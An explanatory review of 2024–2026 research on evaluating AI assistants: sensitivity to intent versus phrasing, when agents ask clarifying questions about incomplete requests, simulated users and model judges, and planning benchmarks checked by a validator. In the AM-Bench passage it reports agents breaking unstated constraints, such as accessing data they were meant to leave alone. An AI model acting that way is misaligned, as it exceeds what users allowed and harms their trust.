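| Question | Model | Intent | Phrasing | Residual | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles crossing a bridge per hour, at various times | LLaMA 3B | 3% | 4% | 93% | 0.06 |
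| Average daily waiting time, in various situations | LLaMA 70B | 76% | 14% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Hours a city's social planning department spends on various tasks | Gemma 27B | 16% | 69% | 14% | 0.18 |

LLaMA 3B gave much the same spread of bicycle counts whatever the time of day or week. Gemma 27B's estimates of the time spent on event coordination clustered around 40 hours a month for some phrasings but were often above 100 for others.

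The overall intent figures are more consistent than the phrasing figures. Under the standard statistical assumptions, average intent sensitivity across the models was about 39% in each of two robustness checks. Average articulation (phrasing) sensitivity was 16% in one check and 27% in the other, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Objections to the definition

A system can be consistently wrong and still pass the test. If the flight assistant subtracted an hour and a half from every answer, it would tell people to arrive about 36 minutes before a domestic flight, but all three shares would stay the same. They would also stay the same if it swapped its domestic and international answers.

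Kunievsky and Evans accept this because they want to measure whether a model responds to the request, separately from whether its answer is right. A model trained only on economic data from 2020 might give outdated answers about 2023 however the user phrased the question, and they would still count it as responding to the user's intent. They present the test as a complement to accuracy, and also show how to apply the same split to right-or-wrong scores to see whether errors cluster around certain purposes or phrasings. The split doesn't help with a model that is always wrong, because its scores don't vary, so a tester also needs an ordinary accuracy check.

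**Translation can change the meaning.** Two people each judged 200 pairs of original questions and paraphrases. One found the intent unchanged in 95% of pairs and the other in 91%. The published examples are mostly faithful, but "warehouse workers" became "warehouse operators" in one, and "a typical city" became "city" in another. Choosing the ten least similar paraphrases may also favour those whose meaning changed.

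The paper argues that drift might change the absolute shares but is unlikely to explain the differences between models, because every model received the same paraphrases. This is only partly convincing, because drift can affect models differently. A model that notices the difference between workers and operators should change its estimate, and the method counts that change as sensitivity to phrasing. The method does not penalize a model that misses the difference because it ignores most of the prompt. Drift could therefore be part of the reason the larger models looked more sensitive.

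Faulty paraphrases can change how models rank on a benchmark. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) found four paraphrases that changed a question's meaning among 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a mathematics benchmark. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. Thomas and Thomas also audited 15 machine-written paraphrases from one category of their own dataset and found that 7 were wrong.

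**Wording can carry information about the user.** Someone who writes "I really can't miss this flight, when should I get there?" probably wants a bigger safety margin than someone who just asks when to arrive, so a good adviser would give them different answers. Kunievsky and Evans worry more about two people who want the same thing but get different answers because of their dialect or education. This can happen because training text links writing style to facts about writers, and a model can learn those links.

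Their framework can accommodate the anxious traveller, because the evaluator may treat that request as a different intent or tolerate a small effect of phrasing. But the score then depends on what the evaluator counts as mere wording, which can be hard to decide. *When Stability Fails* (2026), for example, compared two similar prompts for ranking genes, one stressing statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. For some models, the resulting lists had little in common. A scientist might well want different genes in the two cases, so the change is not necessarily a mistake.

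The experiment also didn't test whether a model could infer an unstated purpose. Every question named the item that defined the intent, such as "yoga" or "typing", so a model could do well by reading that word and ignoring incidental changes around it. That ability is useful, but most people mean more than that by understanding what a user wants.

### Does the finding hold for newer models?

The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none is a reasoning model. Several 2026 studies tested stronger models with reworded questions, but they generally kept the purpose fixed. They therefore tested consistency and provide no intent-sensitivity figure to compare with the 50%.

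Phrasing still seems to affect newer models, though often less than it affects weak ones. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) gave models four equivalent prompts written in different clinical styles. On a scale where 1 means the answers agreed perfectly, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.76 and GPT-5 scored 0.75, while the weaker LLaVA 1.5 and Janus-Pro scored 0.39 and 0.05. Newer models were not always more consistent, since the older Qwen-2 VL scored 0.80.

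Logical rewordings are a harder test. "If it rains, the match is off" is equivalent to "if the match is on, it isn't raining", but the two look different. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests from April on 350 families of such questions. GPT-5.4 was consistently correct on 86.6% of the families, GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%, and the small reasoning model o4-mini on 96.9%.

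Rephrasing questions can change which ones a model gets right without changing its average score much. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and several Qwen3 models, on checked paraphrases. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. But for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the paraphrases.

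Some of this could be chance, so in a later study the group compared rewording questions with repeating them. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to two different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B's answers disagreed 6.6% of the time when the researchers repeated a question and 17.2% when they reworded it.

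They also tested whether reasoning helps by turning it on in six sizes of Qwen3, and the results depended on the task. The share of grade-school mathematics problems that the models got right under every wording rose faster than ordinary accuracy. On general-knowledge questions, that share fell by an average of 10.9 points. Typing errors may be a particular problem for reasoning. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), they lowered GPT-5.4's score in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the frontier systems tested.

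Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phi-4's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 93.4% to 38.2% when it had to answer every rewording of a problem correctly. This was a severe test, because each problem had about 20 rewordings on average. Some rewordings expanded one question into several, and no human checked any of them. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased prompts about whom or what to protect. This suggests that the models' average choices were stable, though individual answers may still have changed.

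These studies support the finding that phrasing influences answers. They do not establish that stronger models are more sensitive to phrasing, and the clinical results suggest they are less sensitive. Most of the models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

### When a surface cue competes with the purpose

In early 2026, researchers began testing models on a question that is trivial for most people. A user who wants to wash a car is 100 meters from the car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive, because the car must be at the car wash. The user states the purpose but not this requirement, and the short distance makes walking seem sensible.

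*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models assigned to walking and driving. Six gave walking the higher probability under all six phrasings of the question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave driving the higher probability every time. Removing or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, while altering the goal had smaller effects in no consistent direction.

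The same study included a control in which the user was going to a coffee shop. At the same distance, the models favoured walking less for the car wash than for the coffee shop, so the purpose influenced them, but not enough to make them recommend driving. This exposes a weakness in the formal definition, because the six models consistently chose the same answer across phrasings and were somewhat sensitive to the purpose, yet still recommended leaving the car at home.

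*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the bare question in all 20 trials. When the prompt required it to set out the situation and the task before answering, the model recommended driving 85% of the time. Supplying details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the rate to only 30%. The model apparently had the knowledge it needed but did not use it until the prompt made it state the goal.

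Such a fix may not work inside a product. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when it received the goal-first instructions alone. When the same instructions were placed in two longer production prompts, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with the other. These results cover a single question, which later models may have seen in training. Even so, a company that tests its trip assistant's model with a short prompt could see very different results from those its customers get, because their requests reach the model along with pages of other instructions.

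## Testing what the system does with incomplete requests

In the variance test of intent, every question named the item the model had to respond to. Real requests often leave out necessary details. The Chicago request, for example, omits the date. An assistant can infer it, perhaps from the couple's mention of their daughter's birthday a few messages earlier. It can also look the date up in their calendar or ask them.

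Whether an assistant should ask a question depends on the situation, so counting its questions isn't enough. *CLEAT* (2026) introduces a method for training agents to ask questions and compares several such methods. It reports that methods that asked about equally often could differ substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed. A test therefore has to include complete requests too, or an assistant that always asks would get full marks.

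In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their requests. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and picked out 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of them, the final wording contained information that the original lacked. The missing information included a limit, such as a period or place, in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

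Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave the incomplete questions to three research agents, one of which was GPT-5.4 with search tools. The agents often went ahead without asking for the missing information. Their reports met the original need significantly less well, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before, so checking only the citations would not have revealed the problem.

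### When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists have a standard way to price a question. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use it in this form:

Value of a question = expected value of the best action after hearing the answer − expected value of the best action now

Suppose the trip assistant has a 30% chance of guessing the wrong weekend, and the couple would need 40 minutes to cancel and rebook after a wrong guess. Guessing would then lose them 0.3 × 40, or 12 minutes, on average. If answering a question would take them 3 minutes and identify the right weekend, asking saves 9 minutes on average. Asking saves time whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. If the chance is only 5%, guessing loses 2 minutes on average, so the assistant should book without asking.

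Asking saves less time when the couple may not know their date. If they know it only half the time, a question cuts the expected loss from 12 minutes to 6, but asking takes 3 minutes, so the net saving is only 3. Looking something up can be better than either guessing or asking. Suppose checking the calendar takes half a minute and reveals the date 80% of the time, and the assistant asks only when that fails. The average time is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.1 minutes.

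These sums are easy once someone has supplied the 30% and the 40 minutes. An assistant has to notice that something is missing and then estimate both figures itself.

### Deleting information from solvable tasks

To test this, a researcher needs requests that are known to lack something important. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made such requests for *LHAW* by removing important information from complete ones. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI systems.

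They started with tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of online tools; SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software; and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm. For MCP-Atlas, they kept only tasks that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three runs. If an agent later failed an incomplete version of one of these tasks, the missing information was therefore a likely reason.

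Gemini 3 Flash next identified the pieces of information in each task. It scored each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on how much harm a wrong value would do (criticality) and on how easily an agent could recover the right one (guessability). A piece's priority for deletion was criticality × (1 − guessability). The required name of an output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing the folder might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The model then deleted one or two pieces and tidied the sentence.

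These ratings come from a model and may be wrong, because it is hard to tell from the text whether a deletion matters. In one payroll task, the agent must calculate each employee's total earnings from attendance data and salary rates and put them in a spreadsheet. The damaged version omits the instruction to calculate but still specifies a column called "Total Earnings", so a careful agent might well work out what to do.

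Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on each variant several times, and compared which of the task's checkpoints each run had passed by the end. They sorted the variants by the results:

- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the runs end in different states.
- **Benign:** every run succeeds, so the agent can reliably fill the gap.

They discarded variants that had become complete requests for something else. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users", which an agent can carry out perfectly and still fail the original test. They used a model judge to look for such cases among variants where every run had reached the same unsuccessful result.

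The sorting depends on which agents were used. A stronger agent might find a file that a weaker one couldn't, which would make an outcome-critical variant benign. The final collection has 285 variants, 100 of them from MCP-Atlas. The table gives the percentage of those 100 that each model solved, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions.

| Model | Complete tasks | One item removed | One removed, can ask | Two items removed | Two removed, can ask |
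|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

The three scores of 100 result from how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 60.5% with one item removed and to 38.7% with two. When it could ask questions, its score rose by 13.2 points in the first case and 41.9 in the second.

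When Opus 4.5 could ask the user questions, it unexpectedly did better with two items missing than with one. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user had more to contribute when more was missing. The result could also be due to chance. The percentages imply 38 variants with one item removed and 62 with two, so the gain of 13.2 points amounts to five variants. The two groups also contain different tasks.

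Asking helped most on outcome-critical variants, as it should have. Opus 4.5's score rose from 14% to 70% on those variants and from 90% to 100% on benign ones.

Two features of the setup inflate these scores. A model passed if any of its three runs succeeded, whereas a customer normally gets one run. The instructions also told agents, "This task may be missing critical information," and pointed them to the tool for asking questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an unwarned agent would suspect that information was missing.

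### Who asks too much, and who too little

Pu and colleagues calculate gain per question by dividing the improvement in a model's score by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions and gained 32 points, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked more than twice as many questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question. It asked questions in 97% of its runs, and a model judge found that it asked too many in 38% of those runs, the highest share of the five models. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest share of such runs with too few questions, at 31%.

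An agent can have a high gain per question and still ask too few questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question on TheAgentCompany, 0.24, because it asked in only 18% of runs. Its total gain was 4.8 points, less than GPT-5.2's 6.5. An agent that asked one excellent question and guessed at everything else would also score very well on this measure.

The value of asking questions depends on the type of task. GPT-5.2's frequent questions were wasteful on MCP-Atlas but very useful on the software repairs, where it asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing from it, but still scored 79%, presumably because it could find many of the missing details in the code. On the outcome-critical repairs, where searching the code had not been enough, GPT-5.2 rose from 0% to 71%, while Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 45% to 48%.

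Instructions can change how often a model asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, and in another that the user was a busy executive. The model asked 266 questions in the first condition and 124 in the second. The extra 142 questions raised its average score for partial progress by about nine points. Whether they were worth asking depends on how valuable the user's time is, which gain per question doesn't measure.

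### Newer models and missing rules

The models in *LHAW* date from 2025. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the second half of 2026: two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. It used six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, with the goal, the context or the constraints either vague or missing. Each model ran in four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs.

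The effect depended on which part of the request was unclear. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with the full request. When the context was unclear, agents mainly used more tokens. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73 points. A customer would see finished work and might not learn until later that the agent had opened a file it was supposed to leave alone.

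The scoring behind that drop enforced rules that the agent had never seen. In one scheduling task, the incomplete request omits a ban on accessing certain data, but an agent that accesses the data still fails. A new human employee given the same request might fail too. The 73-point drop measures how much agents depend on being told the rules, and is weak evidence that they are reckless.

The agents in this experiment received no replies, so even a sensible question left the task unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimated how much asking would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. If a system asked in 40% of runs and succeeded on 80% of complete tasks, those runs would count as having an 80% success rate. This method optimistically assumes that one question would recover all the missing information.

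Even so, the gains in the estimate came mostly from unfinished work, and most of the broken constraints remained. That makes sense, since an agent that can't tell what to produce has a reason to ask, but it can break a rule it doesn't know about without seeing any need to ask. Asking rates also varied more between scaffolds than between models, so a buyer should test the whole product before believing that it asks when necessary.

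*PersonaCUABench* (2026) has even newer models operate a computer to carry out tasks from simulated users with different personalities. When OpenAI announced one of these models, GPT-6 Astra, it said the model asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. On information-finding tasks, Astra asked most often, in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

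The questions were less impressive. Of the 609 the models asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. These figures combine all the models, so Astra's questions may have been better.

Agents can also succeed without finding out what they needed to know. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 ambiguous tasks in which an agent must use first-person video frames to choose an item on a website. Four agents chose correctly in 78 of 112 runs. The run records show that in 69 of those successes, at least two plausible items remained when the agent chose. The agent had received a clarifying answer in only three. Some of the guesses may have been sensible, but the 70% success rate is poor evidence that the agents resolved the ambiguity. A tester should check what the agent knew when it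 acted.

### Requirements that users take for granted

Some requirements are so obvious that people would be surprised to be asked about them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), written for the AI data company Labelbox, presents 205 scenarios involving such requirements. Each takes place on a simulated iPhone, which the agent can explore to find the relevant facts.

In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Besides connecting them, the agent should switch to mono, so that both people hear the full sound, and correct a balance setting that favours the right ear. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to restart it. Other scenarios concern privacy or irreversible actions, such as a request to free up space by deleting old documents when some have no backup.

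Of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro did best, passing 48.3% of scenarios. A pass required meeting every criterion, and GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5% of scenarios and Gemini 3 Pro 38.5%. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, more than the newer GPT-5.1 (20.5%) and GPT-5.2 (33.7%). Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found that the agent had often acted without first checking things like the calendar or the current settings.

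The scenarios are hard by design, so the results don't show that the best assistant mishandles half of what people ask of it. A model generated each scenario. If another model solved it, the first model added complications, such as timing constraints, until the solver failed or the attempts ran out. After human review, a scenario stayed in the collection only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one other got everything right.

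Suppose five models all handle 900 of 1,000 everyday requests, and at least one model fails each of the other 100. A benchmark built only from those 100 might give a model a score of 50%, although it failed only 5% of the original requests. The real failure rate on ordinary requests is unknown, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not sample them. Their results are better suited to comparing models and finding types of mistake, though the comparison may be slightly unfair to the models whose failures helped select the scenarios.

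The agents also could not ask questions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had background assistants in mind, which shouldn't keep interrupting people. But a user may want the agent to ask a short question before deleting their only copy of a document.

### Looking things up and remembering

*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can decide how much to look up. The agent answers questions about the inhabitants of a small simulated town. Someone who asks where Lin Wei is may really want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. Before using any tools, the agent uses a scale from 0 to 1 to rate the gap between the literal question and what the person likely needs. A rating below 0.2 allows no lookups, and one of 0.8 or more allows five. It rates the Lin Wei question 0.6, which allows three lookups, but stops after two because it has found that Lin Wei is busy.

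On 100 questions with an unstated need, the agent with the rating raised average coverage of those needs by 0.07 over a similar agent without it. That is a small gain, and the agent used GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model by now. The more useful finding is that the rating correlated negatively (−0.33) with how much the extra step helped. Li and colleagues conclude that the rating works as a trigger for looking things up, but not as an estimate of how much the lookup will help. The ask-or-guess calculation needs such an estimate, so it would be unreliable in an agent with ratings like these.

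Looking things up can also intrude on people's privacy. Li and colleagues tested agents on 30 factual questions for which some tools were off limits. An agent that called every tool broke the rule every time, while the agent that rated the gap never did. Rating the gap doesn't help when no tool can find the missing fact.

When a request to a personal assistant is incomplete, the missing fact may be in an earlier conversation. *π-Bench* (2026) tests how agents handle this with five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each give the agent 20 tasks in succession. The tasks contain 524 hidden requirements in total, such as a file-naming convention that came up in a previous session.

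The agent can meet each requirement unprompted, ask about it, or do neither, in which case the user eventually brings it up. The proactivity score is the share of requirements that the user did not have to bring up. A separate completeness score measures how much of a checklist the agent's work satisfies.

GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity, 67.0%, with a completeness of 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness, 67.6%, with a proactivity of 65.5%. Models with similar completeness can differ a lot in proactivity. Kimi K2.5 was slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on completeness (61.6% against 60.0%) but far behind on proactivity (43.1% against 57.1%). Kimi's users got similarly complete work but had to spell out more of what they wanted.

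Removing the earlier sessions lowered proactivity by an average of 9.5 points across three models, but completeness by only 2.5. The agents were evidently using what they had learned about the user, an ability that a test made up of isolated requests would miss. However, an agent gets the same proactivity credit for remembering a preference as for asking about it again.

### Answering every reading at once

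When a request has only a few possible meanings, the system can answer all of them and let the user choose. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to write out each meaning with its own answer. The training rewarded the model for covering more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions and penalized it for giving superfluous answers to clear ones.

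On ambiguous database questions like the one about films, the trained model gave every valid answer 74.1% of the time. The same model without the training did so 3.8% of the time when prompted to list the readings, and a version almost 60 times larger did so 18.3% of the time. Human reviewers judged that about nine in ten of the stated readings fitted their accompanying answers, which matters if users are to choose between readings.

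However, on clear questions about a text passage, only 40.7% of the answers the model gave were correct, partly because it kept finding ambiguities that weren't there. Saparina and Lapata also report that their method beat one that asks clarifying questions, scoring 83.0 against 75.1 on similarity to the reference answers. The systems used different underlying models, so this is not a clean comparison of the two strategies.

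Listing alternatives works for answers and drafts, because the user can ignore the wrong ones. The trip assistant could show itineraries for two different weekends, but it should not buy both trips.

### Teaching a model which questions matter

Pranav M R and colleagues tried to train a model directly to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. Qwen3-8B then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and wrote its own version of the description. The reward was the share of hidden details that this version recovered, so a question could raise the reward only if its answer was useful.

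When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the original model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%. Training had therefore improved the model's questions but not its guesses. When the trained model could decide how many questions to ask, it usually stopped too early and recovered less.

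In October 2026, the researchers reported a 76-person study whose design they had registered in advance. Participants saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered the model's questions for as long as they liked. Across 456 rounds, they answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained model and 4.9 from the original, and the trained model's images matched the photographs better. Rounds with the trained model were also shorter, averaging 440 seconds compared with 534, although its questions were wordier and people wrote longer answers.

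The improvement in image similarity was small (0.016 against 0.0085, on a scale whose maximum is 1), and the task was unusually well defined because participants had the target in front of them and could check any detail. A couple planning a weekend, by contrast, may not have decided what they want, and a question about it could start a long discussion.

### Simulated users and model judges

Most of these experiments used a language model to play the user because real people are slow and expensive. In *LHAW*, GPT-4.1 had the complete request, a list of the deleted items and instructions to supply exact values, so it always had the answer if it was in the original request. Real people forget, change their minds or reply "whatever you think", so the points that agents regained by asking are probably closer to a best case.

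In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Agents averaged 0.14 in cases with a contradictory answer and 0.29 in the others, so the simulated users may have caused some of the low scores.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models did not always simulate users more realistically. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes the polite and forgiving behaviour of many simulators as an "easy mode". It also cites work in which assistants did substantially worse with simulators trained on real conversations.

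Simulating users distorts scores by varying amounts. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Changing the model that played the shopper moved success rates by up to nine points, which is more than the gap between many competing products. The simulated shoppers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

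The judges are often models too. In *π-Bench*, GPT-5.4 plays the user and grades the open-ended work, and it also has the highest proactivity score. Audits by experts and other models disagreed with its judgments less than 4% of the time. These audits support the grading, but they don't establish that a real pharmacist would behave like the simulated one. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the iPhone and GPT-5.2 judges the result. The simulation was 98.6% consistent when the researchers repeated the same actions, but it could still consistently differ from a real iPhone.

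In the image study, a small test with people revealed behavior that the simulation had left out. Pranav M R and colleagues had programmed their impatient simulated users to stop answering after a random number of questions, whatever the questions were like. The real participants stopped sooner with the better questioner, perhaps because they felt they had already explained enough. A tester of the trip assistant could use simulated customers to find obvious faults in how it handles hundreds of undated requests, then give it to a few dozen people who are actually planning a weekend trip.

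## Testing planning on problems a program can check

A simulated customer or a model judge can misjudge whether an assistant did what a request called for. Plans are easier to score because a program can check them against a precise description of the problem. Much of the research on planning by language models therefore uses puzzles with exact rules instead of everyday tasks such as planning a weekend in Chicago.

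### A problem with three blocks

The best-known puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks around a table. The hand can hold one block at a time, and each block has room for only one block on top. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and block C is on A. The task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C.

A **state** is the set of facts that are true at one moment. The starting state contains six facts: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, B is clear (nothing is on top of it), C is clear, and the hand is empty.

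The **goal** is a shorter list of facts, in this case that A is on B and B is on C. Any state that contains both facts meets the goal.

An **action** has **preconditions**, which must be true before it can happen, and **effects**, which are the facts it makes true or false. Standard Blocksworld has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds x | All three preconditions |
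| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | Both preconditions |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; y is clear | All three preconditions |

To find the state after an action, a program takes the current state, removes the facts the action makes false, and adds the facts it makes true. All other facts stay the same.

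PDDL divides such a description between a domain file (the possible facts and actions) and a task file (the blocks, the starting state and the goal), so the same domain file works for any number of Blocksworld problems. In PDDL, picking up a block looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
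               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

### How a validator checks a plan

Here are two plans for the three blocks. The bottom-first plan builds the tower from the bottom up, while the top-first plan starts by putting A on B, the first condition listed in the goal.

| Step | Bottom-first plan | Check | Top-first plan | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Legal | Unstack C from A | Legal |
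| 2 | Put down C | Legal | Put down C | Legal |
| 3 | Pick up B | Legal | Pick up A | Legal |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Legal | Stack A on B | Legal |
| 5 | Pick up A | Legal | Pick up B | Illegal |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Legal, goal reached | Stack B on C | Not reached |

The validator starts from the six facts and checks each action against the current state. After step 2, all three blocks are on the table and clear, and the hand is empty. In the bottom-first plan, the hand then puts B on C. B is still clear, so A can go on top of it at step 6. The final state contains both goal facts, so the validator accepts the plan.

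In the top-first plan, stacking A on B makes "B is clear" false. B must be clear to be picked up, so the validator rejects the plan at step 5. A person skimming the plan might not notice the error, because the plan contains a step for each part of the goal. Specialists can miss a step too. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gives "stack a on b" as a complete solution to a problem in which every block is on the table and the hand is empty. Under the standard rules, the hand has to pick up block a first.

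A validator also rejects a plan that doesn't reach the goal, even if every action in it is legal. The standard validator is VAL, used for years by the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. VAL checks a plan only against the description it is given, so if the description included a train that isn't in the real timetable, VAL would accept a trip that relied on it.

### Any plan or a shortest plan

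The bottom-first plan takes six actions, and no plan for this problem is shorter. All three blocks have to move at least once (C because it is in A's way), and each move takes two actions.

A planner that starts with the top of the tower can still reach the goal by taking A off B again, putting it on the table and then building from the bottom. The whole plan takes ten actions, and VAL would also accept it. Researchers call the search for any valid plan satisficing planning and the search for a plan with the lowest total cost optimal planning. If every action has the same cost, an optimal plan is one with the fewest actions.

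Optimal planning is harder than finding any valid plan because it requires ruling out every shorter plan. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up always works, but it can take many more actions than necessary. Swapping the top two blocks of a ten-block tower this way takes 36 actions, whereas the shortest plan takes eight.

### From PlanBench to o1

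*PlanBench* (2022), from which La Malfa and colleagues took some of their problems, was created partly to track progress. In its published baselines, InstructGPT-3 and GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests.

Two years later the results on ordinary Blocksworld were better but still poor. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues tested models on 600 PlanBench problems with three to five blocks in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). The best model without special training in reasoning, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. On Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems under different names, no such model reached 5%.

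In the disguised problems shown in an appendix to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The preconditions and effects are unchanged, so the problems are just as easy for a classical planner to solve.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, then solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones, and 37.3% of those with random strings as names. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. It solved 23.6% of these. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved all 600 small problems whichever names were used, in an average of 0.12 seconds each. On the ordinary ones, o1-preview took about 40 seconds each.

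*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) found similarly mixed results for nine models from 2024 and early 2025. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode did best, each solving 63.4% of 93 problems from five domains. Models did fairly well at stacking blocks and running elevators, but all of them struggled with a robot bartender that has to keep its glasses clean and can hold only one thing at a time. o1's plans had the highest share of actions that could be executed, at only 73.4%.

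### New problems and stronger models

The results changed with the next generation of models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared several models with three classical planners, two of which had won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. A later version of the paper added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the competition. The models could not have seen these tasks in training, although they had certainly seen descriptions of Blocksworld and other well-known domains. The tasks were also much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks instead of five.

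Each model received the domain file, the task file, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It could not use tools and had one attempt per task. VAL checked every plan. The researchers also made an obfuscated version of every task by replacing the names of the actions, facts and objects with random strings.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
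|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
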